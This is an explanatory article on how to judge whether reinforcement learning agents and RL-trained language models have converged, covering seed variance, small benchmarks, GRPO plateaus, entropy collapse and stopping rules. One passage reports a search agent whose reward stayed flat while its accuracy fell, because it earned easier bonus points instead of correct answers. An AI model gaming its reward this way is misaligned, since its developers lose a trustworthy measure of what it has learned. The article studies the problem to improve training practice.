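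The formula also assumes that reward rises once and then levels off. The simulated agents of Schaul and colleagues passed through several plateaus, each longer than the one before. Fitting the formula to the first rise alone could have produced an estimated ceiling that was precise and stable across seeds but far too low.

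## Do the same problems arise when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

The same problems arise, but to different degrees. Training runs of a language model often give more similar results than runs of a game-playing agent. But researchers can rarely afford to repeat the language model runs, and they often test the results on only a few dozen questions.

### How the training works

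The agent is a language model that has already been trained on large amounts of text. It receives a question, such as a mathematics problem, and writes several answers. A program checks each answer against the known solution, or a second model scores it. The training algorithm then makes the better answers more likely.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares answers to the same question. The learning signal for each answer is its advantage:

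(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73, and each of the six wrong ones has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

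Runs can take a great deal of compute. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 32 billion weights to write programs. One run occupied 256 GPUs for about 44 hours, or roughly 11,000 GPU-hours. Training one method ten times would take more than 110,000 GPU-hours.

### Three sources of error in a score

A model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The test questions may also happen to suit it. Finally, a second training run would have produced a different model. The choice of questions adds a term to Bjorck and colleagues' formula for the variance of an average score. If researchers train R models and each writes K answers to each of N questions, the variance is roughly

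B/R + Q/N + A/(R × N × K)

where B is again the variance between training runs, Q is the variance between questions in how often the model solves them, and A is the variance between answers to the same question. Sampling more answers shrinks only the last term.

On a test of 30 questions, either of the last two terms can be large. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each question, its score will vary between runs of the test with a standard deviation of 8.4 points. If it always solves nine of the questions and never solves the rest, its score will be 30% every time, but a different set of 30 questions could easily give 20% or 40%. When two models answer the same questions, part of this second error cancels out.

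Selecting by a noisy score adds a bias. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 mathematics problems that a model had failed 128 times in a row. When the same model made 128 new attempts at each, it solved about 19% of them. A problem that a model solves on 1% of attempts has a 28% chance of going unsolved in the first 128 attempts and a 72% chance of being solved in the next 128.

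Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar problem with evaluating checkpoints. A search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions but 55.6% on 500. When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500, so the smaller test could not rank neighbouring checkpoints reliably.

### Which gains survived a retest

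Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much testing alone can change a result in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They tested nine published models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and 13 points on AMC 2023, which has 40. The paper describes variation of 5 to 15 points as a standard deviation, but the AIME 2024 standard deviations in its results table are all below 9, so 15 points is probably the gap between the best and worst seeds.

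Other testing conditions also affected scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, shifted some scores by up to 15 points. The same model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even though the researchers averaged over several seeds.

They then retested published models under common conditions, using ten seeds for AIME and three for MATH500, which has 500 questions. The table gives each model's percentage of correct answers. It lists each starting model, then versions that other teams had trained further with reinforcement learning.

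| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (starting model) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (starting model) | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |

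The Open-RS models' developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, they considered only DeepScaleR's gains robust. R1-Distill had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, which may have left less to gain. Reinforcement learning helped the less refined Qwen models much more, raising their MATH500 scores by 15 to 19 points in the table.

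The paper's verdict on some methods may be too harsh. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 has a standard error of about 2.3 over the ten seeds, so it is probably a real difference on those 30 questions. It is doubtful whether the gain extends to other questions, since it was only 1.7 points on AIME 2025. Oat-Zero's gain on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025. The paper attributes such drops to overfitting. Several methods showed the same pattern, but they were all tested on the same 30 AIME 2025 questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

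### How much do training runs differ?

That retest varied the seeds only when generating answers. Each method still had a single trained model, so the results cannot show how well the method would do in another training run.

Verma estimates, from experiments on one or a few GPUs, that the standard deviation between reinforcement learning runs is about 5 percentage points. At that level of variation, the usual sample-size formula gives 16 runs per method to detect a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain, and about 99 for a 2-point gain. Some of the variation may come from testing, since sampling error alone can reach 5 points on a 100-question test.

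In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Testing can't explain this spread, because each run was scored on the same 1,000 questions without random sampling. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the training recipe. Before running this check, they had built five more sets of training data to fix what they took for a data problem.

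These three runs show that a language model's final score can depend heavily on the seed even when its training data are fixed. The weak run's score dropped partly because it left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two. All three runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, so they are not evidence about reinforcement learning specifically.

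At the other extreme, Zheng and colleagues trained their 32-billion-weight model with three seeds under each of three reward rules. On a programming benchmark, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points for every rule. Four other 2026 papers also found fairly small differences between repeated reinforcement learning runs: *SD-Search*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues, for an agent that answers questions with a search engine; *DAGent*, for a research agent; *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, for a model that reasons about images; and *MLToolBench*, for an agent that develops machine-learning software.

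| Model and training | Runs per method | Standard deviation, in points | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek reasoning, supervised | 3 | 4.4 | 1,000 questions |
| Search agent, 3 billion weights | 5 | 0.8 | Average of seven benchmarks |
| The same search agent | 5 | 2.6 | One benchmark of 125 questions |
| Research agent, 8 billion | 3 | Below 1.6 | Three benchmarks, separately |
| Image reasoning, 9 billion | 3 | 0.3 | Average of 14 benchmarks |
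| Programming, 7 billion | 3 | 0.7–1.0 | One benchmark |
| Programming, 32 billion | 3 | 0.5 or less | One benchmark |
| Software agent, 35 billion | 3 | 1.0 | One benchmark |

With a standard deviation of 1 point, about six runs per method are enough to detect a 2-point gain. A team may be able to do six runs but not 99, so this difference can determine whether it can check its own result.

### Why the estimates disagree

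The choice of test explains part of the disagreement. Averaging over many benchmarks cancels much of the chance variation in each, as the two rows for the search agent show. *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (2026) likewise reports that image-reasoning models trained with two seeds varied eight times as much in their scores on a single geometry test as in their average over other benchmarks.

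Runs that start from the same trained model also have less room to diverge than game agents that start from random weights. All the runs in *MLToolBench* began from one fine-tuned model, and the paper notes that its figure covers only the reinforcement learning stage. Repeating the fine-tuning for each run could widen the spread. A larger model may also reduce the spread, since the 32-billion-weight programming model varied less than the 7-billion one, although the two also differed in their earlier training.

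Alternatively, most runs may agree closely while a few fail, as happened with PPO on pendulum-swingup. Two of the Greek runs were 0.2 points apart, and the third accounted for nearly all of the standard deviation. If one run in ten fails like this, a set of three runs will include no failures 73% of the time.

If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 4.4 points estimated from three runs is compatible with a true value from 2.3 to 28, and an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with 0.3 to 3.1. Zheng and colleagues found similarly low values under three reward rules, which strengthens their result. They also found that behaviour can change while the score stays steady. Under the strictest rule, the share of hard problems on which the model wrote an incorrect program had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, although the overall score barely changed.

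Three runs were enough to show that the new image-reasoning method improved on the standard one, because it gained 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points while each method's score varied by only about 0.3 between runs. By contrast, *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* reports gains of 1.0 and 0.7 points with its two seeds, and a p-value of 0.00027 after pooling 21,342 question records. The p-value is strong evidence that these particular trained models differ, but only two pairs of runs support the claim that the method is better.

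### Reward can stall because the answers are all alike

GRPO learns only from questions on which some of the model's answers are correct and others are incorrect. If the model solves a question half the time, 99% of groups of eight answers contain both correct and incorrect answers. That share falls to 34% at a success rate of 95%, and to 8% at 99%. Learning therefore slows as training accuracy rises, even if the model still fails on harder problems elsewhere.

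*Too Correct to Learn* (2026) studies small models trained on mathematics problems they can already mostly solve. With a model of 4 billion weights, a method that makes the model explore more varied answers scored 15.1 points higher than GRPO on AIME 2025 and 13.5 points higher on AIME 2024. Each test has only 30 questions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but a gain on both tests suggests that training with GRPO had stalled before the model had learned all it could.

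To identify this cause, Verma recommends recording the share of groups whose answers all earn the same reward. If that share is high and accuracy on separate questions is flat, the training data probably need to change. If the share is low, the model may still be learning. In Verma's runs, the training curves lagged behind the model's ability by about 50 to 100 steps, so a plateau of ten steps was not a reason to stop training. One mathematics run had no learning signal on 70% of its steps and still improved steadily on the others.

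The reward can also stay flat while the model gets worse. One of Verma's search agents earned points for correct answers and extra points for backing them with sources and avoiding unnecessary searches. Its reward held at about 0.50 while its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the extra points were easier to earn. Rewarding correctness alone was not a solution, since that agent collapsed and made large numbers of needless tool calls. A more successful reward was

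F + F × sigmoid(F) × (extra points)

where F measures how closely the answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1, and the sigmoid is a smooth function that rises from 0.50 to 0.73 over that range. If the extra points come to 0.5, a completely wrong answer now earns 0 instead of 0.5, and a perfect one earns about 1.37.

### Entropy collapse and prolonged training

Answers can also become alike because training has narrowed the model to one way of writing them. Its entropy falls sharply, its attempts at a question become nearly identical, and their rewards stop differing. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from NVIDIA, treats this entropy collapse as a main obstacle to long training runs. In the report's experiments, sampling words more randomly delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

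The NVIDIA team combined several remedies. They skipped questions on which the model always succeeded or always failed. GRPO, like PPO, usually limits increases in a word's probability to 20%. The team raised this limit to 40%, so a promising word with a probability of 0.010 could rise to 0.014 instead of 0.012. A small penalty kept the model close to a reference copy of itself. Because this penalty grew as the model changed, the team sometimes replaced the reference with a recent copy and restarted the optimizer.

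One team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights in eight stages, using about 16,000 GPU-hours. The first stage ended with unstable training and falling scores on the validation questions. After a reset, scores rose again with the same settings. A later stage ended when the model began repeating its answers without stopping, so the team penalized answers that did not end properly. Scores then levelled off, and rose again after two more resets and an increase from 16 to 32 answers per question.

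By the end, the model had gained 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains are strong evidence that the model could still improve after the earlier plateaus, but weaker evidence about which changes worked, because the team made several in a single sequence of runs and chose them after looking at the results. Some of the validation questions also came from the benchmarks used for the final scores.

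Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning generally makes a model's answers less varied. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how often trained models solved a problem at least once in ten attempts. This rate should fall if the attempts become too similar, but they found no consistent fall. However, DeepScaleR's advantage over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten. Much of its improvement may therefore have come from more reliably solving problems that the starting model could already solve occasionally.

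### Training can collapse after a long plateau

Longer training does not always improve results. Labiad and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write hints for a larger model, whose weights stayed fixed. They measured the share of 1,000 difficult problems that the larger model solved at least once in 128 attempts. This share rose for about 200 steps and then stayed between 38% and 40% for hundreds more.

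Around step 750, one of their two runs fell to about 28% and recovered only partly. Ten repeated tests of the larger model without hints had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a drop of 10 points is far too large to be sampling error. The hint-writing model's entropy had risen sharply, the opposite of entropy collapse, and the model was writing longer and longer answers. Near step 720, about 60% of them were cut off at the length limit. Khatri and colleagues had seen the same warning sign in their unstable runs.

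The collapsed run rewarded hints by how reliably the best one led to correct answers. The other run rewarded any success and remained stable until it ended at step 750. One run of each is weak evidence that the second reward is safer. The comparison also depends on when training stops. The first run was ahead at step 200, level with the second by step 300, and had collapsed by step 750.

A collapse can also begin while the reward is still rising. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked the probability that a search agent assigned to correct responses. This probability fell steadily between steps 60 and 120, while the reward increased. After step 120, the probability fell sharply, the updates became very large, and training collapsed.

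Deng and colleagues trace the problem to GRPO giving every part of a response the same advantage. When an agent makes a good search and then draws the wrong conclusion, the algorithm penalizes the search as well. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses began with a search that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. Training became stable when they added a penalty that applies only when an update makes a response less likely. This supports their explanation, though a penalty that limits harmful updates might also help if the collapse had another cause.

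### Test scores can rise after training accuracy has levelled off

Training reward and test accuracy can also diverge in a more desirable way. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single mathematics problem, which asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The model wrote 1,024 answers to the problem at each training step. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with the best single problem, about the same as with a set of 1,209 problems that included it.

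Training accuracy on the sail problem levelled off near 100% before step 100, but average test accuracy rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, test accuracy rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, also long after training accuracy had levelled off. This larger rise is more convincing, because a difference of a few points between two checkpoints could be partly luck.

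Wang and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the part of the algorithm that reinforces successful answers, and that encouraging varied answers was important. But the model could improve without learning much mathematics. Some of the gain came from putting answers in the expected format, and training that only encouraged varied answers, with no reward for correctness, raised the score on MATH500 by 27.4 points.

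Late in training, the model's reasoning on the sail problem became an unreadable mixture of languages around the correct calculation, but its answers to test questions stayed readable and accurate. The training curve showed neither the strange reasoning nor the continuing improvement on the tests.

The pattern was reversed with the set of 1,209 problems. Training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, but test accuracy had not improved significantly since step 1,000.

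## What evidence would justify saying that an agent has converged?

Researchers often report that an agent has converged without giving readers a way to check. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in research that applies deep reinforcement learning to computer security tasks such as defending networks, detecting intrusions or finding vulnerabilities.

The search produced 1,603 papers. The review covered the 66 that had appeared in a leading venue or averaged more than ten citations a year, and whose main contribution was applying deep reinforcement learning to a security problem. These were published between 2018 and 2025. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for 11 methodological problems and graded each problem as present, partly present or absent. They gave the same grade 81.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better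 than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.712. The reviewers settled their disagreements by discussion and chose the milder grade when the evidence was ambiguous.

| What the paper should provide | Missing | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demonstration that the policy converged before training ended | 28 papers (42.4%) | 19 (28.8%) | 19 (28.8%) |
| Several runs, with an analysis of how they vary | 38 papers (57.6%) | 6 (9.1%) | 22 (33.3%) |

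Failing to demonstrate convergence was the most common of the 11 problems. Because the reviewers leaned towards the milder grade, the true figures may be somewhat worse. The figures come from fairly prominent papers in a single field, so they may not hold elsewhere. They show only that readers of most of these papers can't tell whether the agents were still learning.

### A plateau with little variation between runs

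McFadden and colleagues illustrate their own standard with MiniCAGE, a simulated company network in which an agent must keep an attacker away from a critical server. They trained PPO with its default settings and with three variations, which changed the learning rate, the discount factor or the limit on policy updates. They ran each version 20 times for 2.5 million steps per run. With the default settings and with the changed limit, the mean return levelled off between 2.0 and 2.5 million steps and the runs varied little, so McFadden and colleagues count these two versions as relatively converged. The other two versions were still improving, and their runs varied more.

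This standard has several advantages. It uses data that researchers already have, and it catches the most obvious mistake, stopping while the return is still climbing. Averaging 20 independent runs also cuts the noise in the mean curve by a factor of about 4.5, which makes a slow trend easier to see. The standard is also undemanding, since McFadden and colleagues require only that the policy reach a stable strategy, "even if sub-optimal".

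But runs can agree because they all learned the same poor policy, as in Bhandari and Russo's two-state task. In MiniCAGE the theoretical maximum return is zero, so a reader can at least see how far a plateau lies below that maximum. McFadden and colleagues also found that changing a single setting could drastically change the return at 2.5 million steps. A plateau reached with one group of settings is therefore weak evidence about the return other settings would reach.

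Researchers can also stop every run too early. If the learning rate falls to zero on the same schedule in all 20 runs, all 20 curves flatten together. The curves can also flatten together when progress depends on a rare discovery. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of discovering a useful skill in any 500,000 steps. There is an 82% chance that none of the 20 agents discovers it during the last 500,000 steps of training, so the curves would probably look flat and consistent. After another 50 million steps, about 63% of the agents would have found it.

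The variation between runs is also easy to underestimate. The shaded bands in the MiniCAGE plot are 95% confidence intervals for the mean, so individual runs are spread much more widely than the bands. Rare failures may not appear. Patterson and colleagues found that DQN failed in about 5% of runs on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. At that rate, ten runs will include no failures 60% of the time, and 20 runs will include none 36% of the time.

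### Rules for declaring a plateau

An explicit rule makes the judgement less dependent on the reader's eye. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, needed one to compare how soon three training runs of a language model levelled off. They measured accuracy on validation problems every five training steps, fitted a smooth curve (a fifth-degree polynomial) to the results, and looked for the earliest point that met two conditions:

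- Over the next 10% of the run, the curve changes by no more than 2% of its total range.
- The highest later value on the curve is above the current one by no more than 10% of the range.

Both conditions must hold continuously for 6% of the run, so a brief pause doesn't count. Neither tolerance can be smaller than 0.005.

For example, suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60% over 1,000 steps. To count as converged, the run must change by no more than 0.8 points over the next 100 steps, and its best later value must be no more than 4 points higher. A run can therefore count as converged even if it later improves by another tenth of what it has already gained.

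The second condition is more useful because it excludes a flat stretch that comes before a large rise. But it requires the later part of the curve, so researchers can't use the rule to decide when to stop training, and its result can change if training continues. For example, a run's accuracy might climb steadily to 40% over the first 300 steps, stay there until step 1,000, climb to 80% over the next 300 steps and then stay flat. Without smoothing, the rule places convergence at about step 294 if the run ends at step 1,000, and at about step 1,288 if it ends at step 2,000.

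The second condition also limits later gains but not later losses. If accuracy had stayed at 40% until step 700 and then fallen to zero, the rule would still place convergence at about step 294. Jia and colleagues used the rule only to identify when finished runs plateaued, and it suits that purpose better than testing for convergence in general.

Researchers need a stopping rule that uses only past results. In *Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Composition of Quantum Circuit Optimisation Passes*, Mills, Williams and colleagues (2026) trained PPO to choose a sequence of software procedures that simplify a quantum circuit. They stopped a run when its average reward on validation circuits had not improved for more than five measurements, or after 300,000 steps at the latest. All nine of their runs stopped early, typically after about 150,000 steps. One further run took about three hours to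 reach its stopping point at 135,168 steps, so at the same speed the full 300,000 would have taken about 6.6 hours.

A run that stops under this rule has gone six measurements without a new record, which is fairly weak evidence of convergence when measurements are noisy. The record is partly due to luck, and it gets harder to beat as the run goes on. If a curve is flat apart from independent noise, the record from its first 20 measurements has a 77% chance of standing through the next six. The record can also stand that long while the agent is still improving slowly. Mills and colleagues reserved about 40,000 circuits for validation, which should keep the chance error in each measurement small. The rule is much less reliable when each measurement comes from ten test episodes.

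Other researchers look at more than the reward. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes signs of "healthy convergence" in the training of language models. Entropy falls gradually and settles a little above zero, while reward rises steadily and levels off at a high value. The clip ratio (how often the algorithm's limit on policy changes takes effect) and the KL divergence (how far the model has moved from a reference copy) remain stable late in training. In a local optimum, by contrast, entropy drops rapidly towards zero, reward stops improving, and the clip ratio stays high although the policy barely changes in any useful way.

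These signs help with diagnosis, but they have no numerical thresholds, so two researchers could reach different verdicts on the same run. Reward levels off whether an agent has reached the highest level it could or stalled below it, and the height of the plateau can distinguish the two only if that level is known. The evidence on entropy is mixed. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a method that slowed the fall in entropy raised a model's average score on mathematics tests from 61.6 to 65.0. But Jia and colleagues improved accuracy with a method that generally lowered entropy.

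### A slow trend hidden in noise

Whether an agent meets a plateau rule can depend as much on the rule's settings as on the agent. Suppose an agent's true return rises by 0.2 points per evaluation, and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. The agent gains 20 points over 100 evaluations, but neighbouring measurements typically differ by about 11 points, so the rise is hard to see over a short stretch.

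A researcher compares the average of the first half of a window with that of the second half, and calls the curve flat if the two differ by less than a chosen tolerance. The table shows how often the rising curve and a truly flat curve pass this test.

| Evaluations in the window | Tolerance, in points | Flat curve called flat | Rising curve called flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 35% | 31% |
| 20 | 5 | 74% | 69% |
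| 20 | 10 | 97% | 96% |
| 100 | 2 | 68% | Below 0.1% |
| 100 | 5 | 99% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 10 | Almost 100% | 50% |

With 20 evaluations, the rule barely distinguishes agents that are still improving from those that are not. A wider tolerance makes it classify more curves as flat, whether they are flat or rising. With 100 evaluations and a tolerance of 5 points, the rule separates flat curves from rising ones well. At a tolerance of 10, it classifies half the rising curves as flat, because the agent improves by exactly 10 points between the two halves of the curve.

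Reducing the noise doesn't always help. If the researcher uses four times as many test episodes, the noise falls by 50%, but the rule with 20 evaluations and a tolerance of 5 classifies the rising curve as flat 91% of the time. The true difference between the two halves is only 2 points, so more precise measurements make the measured difference more likely to fall within the tolerance.

Reporting an interval for the change is more informative than calling the curve flat. With 100 evaluations and the original noise, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the halves extends about 4 points either way. If the measured difference is zero, the researcher can rule out a rise of much more than 4 points. With 20 evaluations, a rise of 9 points would still be plausible.

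These calculations assume that noise is independent across evaluations, which is often untrue because a lucky or harmful change to the policy can persist. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) concluded that learning curves from Atari games behave more like an accumulation of random shocks than like noise around a fixed trend. The evidence is mixed, since a statistical test rejected a pure accumulation of shocks in 72% of the runs. But even partial accumulation would make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow.

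Random changes that accumulate can also produce a flat curve by chance. Suppose the return moves up or down at random at each evaluation, with a standard deviation of 1 point per step. Over 100 evaluations it will typically move about 10 points, but about 16% of the time it will end within 2 points of where it began. A second run would probably not show the same plateau.

### Trying to move the agent off its plateau

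Researchers can learn more by trying to show that the agent has not converged, most directly by training it several times longer. A later rise or collapse refutes the claim that the return had settled, while a flat curve extends the claim to a longer period. Patterson and colleagues suggest using very long runs to test whether an agent stays near its best performance after reaching it. The extra training is a test only if the learning rate stays large enough for the agent to change.

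Longer training is also the check that takes the most compute. Extending all 20 runs to four times their length quadruples the compute, while extending only five increases it by 75%. No training length can prove that an agent has converged, because performance can rise again even after a very long plateau, as in Schaul and colleagues' simulations.

A check that takes less compute is to resume training from a saved checkpoint with a larger step size or more exploration for a while. If the return then climbs past its old level, the plateau was not the best the agent could do. If it drops and returns to the same level, the policy is stable against a disturbance of that size, though a larger one might have a different effect. Bhandari and Russo's agent, for example, settles on never going right. If a researcher raises its chance of going right to 20%, further training returns that chance to zero,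 but after an increase to 40%, training leads the agent to go right, where it incurs no penalty. Smaller steps are also worth trying, since the stalled robot agents studied by Beukman and colleagues needed them.

Jia and colleagues tested the effect of extra exploration on a language model with 8 billion weights. For the first 500 steps, one run used ordinary GRPO and two others added different forms of a bonus for higher entropy. All three then continued for 500 steps without a bonus. Both bonuses raised entropy, but neither run ended with higher accuracy. This suggests that low entropy was not the main obstacle in this setting. The evidence is limited because each version had only one run and the bonuses came early in training rather than after the model had plateaued.

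Researchers can also make several copies of one checkpoint and continue training each with a different seed. If some copies improve or collapse while others stay flat, the return had not settled, and a single continuation could easily have missed this. Five continuations, each a fifth as long as the original run, take as much compute as one more run. However, agreement between them isn't evidence that independent runs would agree, because chance events before the checkpoint affect all the copies. Five continuations could also easily miss a fairly common failure.

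### Checking the policy as well as the return

An agent can change its preferred actions without losing reward, so researchers who say that the policy has settled need to measure the policy itself. They can save a fixed set of situations, record the agent's action probabilities in them at each checkpoint, and calculate how much probability has moved between actions. This requires no further training if they have kept the checkpoints.

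Comparing checkpoints separated by different numbers of updates is particularly useful. If 5% of the policy's action probability has moved after 1,000 updates, and still only 5% after 100,000, the policy is probably fluctuating within a narrow range. If the figure grows from 5% to 40%, the policy is drifting, even if the return looks flat. The result depends on which situations the researcher saves for the comparison, so the set should include rare but important ones.

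For language models, Jia and colleagues recalculate the probabilities of the same stored answers after an update and measure how far the odds have shifted from the worst answer to a question towards the best. This measures how strongly training favours higher-rewarded answers, but it excludes questions whose answers all earned the same reward. To detect drift between equally good answers, a researcher would have to compare their probabilities as well.

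Claiming that the policy is globally optimal requires comparing it with a known optimum or an upper bound, and a single better policy would refute the claim. The comparison can take almost no computation if someone has already calculated the optimum, but otherwise it can take far more than the original training.

An upper bound is less useful when no agent can reach it. Mills and colleagues define the reward as the share of a circuit's two-qubit gates that the agent removes. These gates are usually the main source of errors, but most circuits need some of them, so few circuits allow the maximum reward of 1. The agents averaged 0.577 on test circuits, compared with 0.418 for the best standard sequence of procedures. On 930 of the more complex circuits, Mills and colleagues compared one agent with searches that tried many sequences of the same procedures. The agent beat the two simplest searches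 and did about as well as the more extensive ones. Its results against these searches are better evidence than its distance from 1 that it is close to the best achievable result, although a better sequence may exist.

Changing the training method can also show that a plateau was not the model's limit. Jia and colleagues trained two language models with six existing methods until accuracy levelled off, then repeated the training with one change. They gave each question a fixed total reward and divided it among the correct answers, so that questions the model could already solve had less influence on training. Average test scores rose for all six methods on both models, by 2.9 to 6.7 points. They ran each version only once, and several tests had just 30 or 40 questions. Even so, the consistency across 12 comparisons is good evidence that the original methods had stopped short of what the models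 could learn. They call this premature convergence, as opposed to natural convergence.

Testing an agent in changed conditions shows whether its strategy generalizes, not whether its return has settled on the original task. Mills and colleagues trained nine agents on circuits with three to seven qubits. They tested one on circuits with eight to 12 qubits and more gates, where it removed 55.7% of the two-qubit gates on average, nearly the same share as on the original circuits. They tested only one because all nine had performed similarly on the original circuits. Testing the other eight would have needed no further training, and would have shown whether agents with similar returns also perform equally well on larger circuits.

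### Measuring stability over time and across runs

Chan and colleagues developed measures of stability that are separate from average performance. To measure variation over time, they calculate the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) of the changes between successive evaluations within a moving window. Using changes instead of returns stops steady improvement from counting as instability.

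They also measure risk, meaning how bad the worst results are. For short-term risk, they average the largest drops between successive evaluations, such as the worst 5%. For long-term risk, they use drawdown, how far the return has fallen below its previous best. If an agent's returns are 80, 90, 85, 70 and 88, its drawdowns are 0, 0, 5, 20 and 2. In the microgrid run that collapsed and recovered, the drawdown reached almost 1.4 million points.

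Chan and colleagues smooth the curves from different runs and calculate the interquartile range between them, then average the final returns of the worst runs. They also calculate the interquartile range and the average of the worst returns over repeated tests of a finished policy. All these measures take little computation once the results are saved, but they depend on choices such as window size and training length. Researchers should therefore report these choices and keep them the same for every agent they compare.

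The measures can distinguish between algorithms with similar average performance. Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated control tasks. SAC and TD3, an improved version of DDPG, had similar median returns, the highest of the five, but SAC was more stable than TD3 on every measure taken during training. Stability during training doesn't guarantee a stable finished policy, though. Both algorithms ranked fairly low on stability when the researchers tested their finished policies repeatedly.

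A good stability score doesn't show that the agent has learned anything, since an agent that always earns zero is perfectly stable. Some measures also miss certain changes. For example, if the return falls by exactly 1 point at every evaluation, the interquartile range of the changes is zero because they are all identical. The drawdown does reveal this decline because it keeps growing, which is why Chan and colleagues recommend using the measures together.

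### Matching the claim to the evidence

No finite experiment can show that nothing would change if training continued forever. A researcher can still make a precise claim by stating how long the agent trained, how many runs there were and how large a change the measurements could have missed. The example claims below use invented numbers.

| What has converged | Minimum evidence | Defensible wording |
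|---|---|---|
| The return | Evaluation returns for each run, an interval for the remaining trend, and some runs trained several times longer with a learning rate that still allows change | "Between 1 million and 4 million steps, average evaluation return changed by less than 5 points in each of the five runs we extended." |
| The policy | Action probabilities in a fixed set of situations, compared across both short and long stretches of training | "After 1 million steps, an average of less than 1% of the probability moved between actions in 10,000 saved situations, even between distant checkpoints." |
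| The weights or value estimates | Direct measurements of their change while the learning rate is still substantial, or a proof whose conditions the experiment meets | "At a constant learning rate, the weights changed by less than 0.1% over the last million updates." |
| The policy, to an optimum | For a global optimum, a known best return or an upper bound close to the agent's return. For a local optimum, disturbances of several kinds and sizes that lead to no improvement | Global: "The policy earns at least 98% of the maximum possible return." Local: "The return came back to the same level after every disturbance we tried." |
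| The result across independent runs | The final return of every run, with enough runs to detect the failure rate that matters | "All 30 runs ended between 80 and 86 points. At 95% confidence, fewer than 10% of runs would end outside the range we count as success, 75 points or more." |
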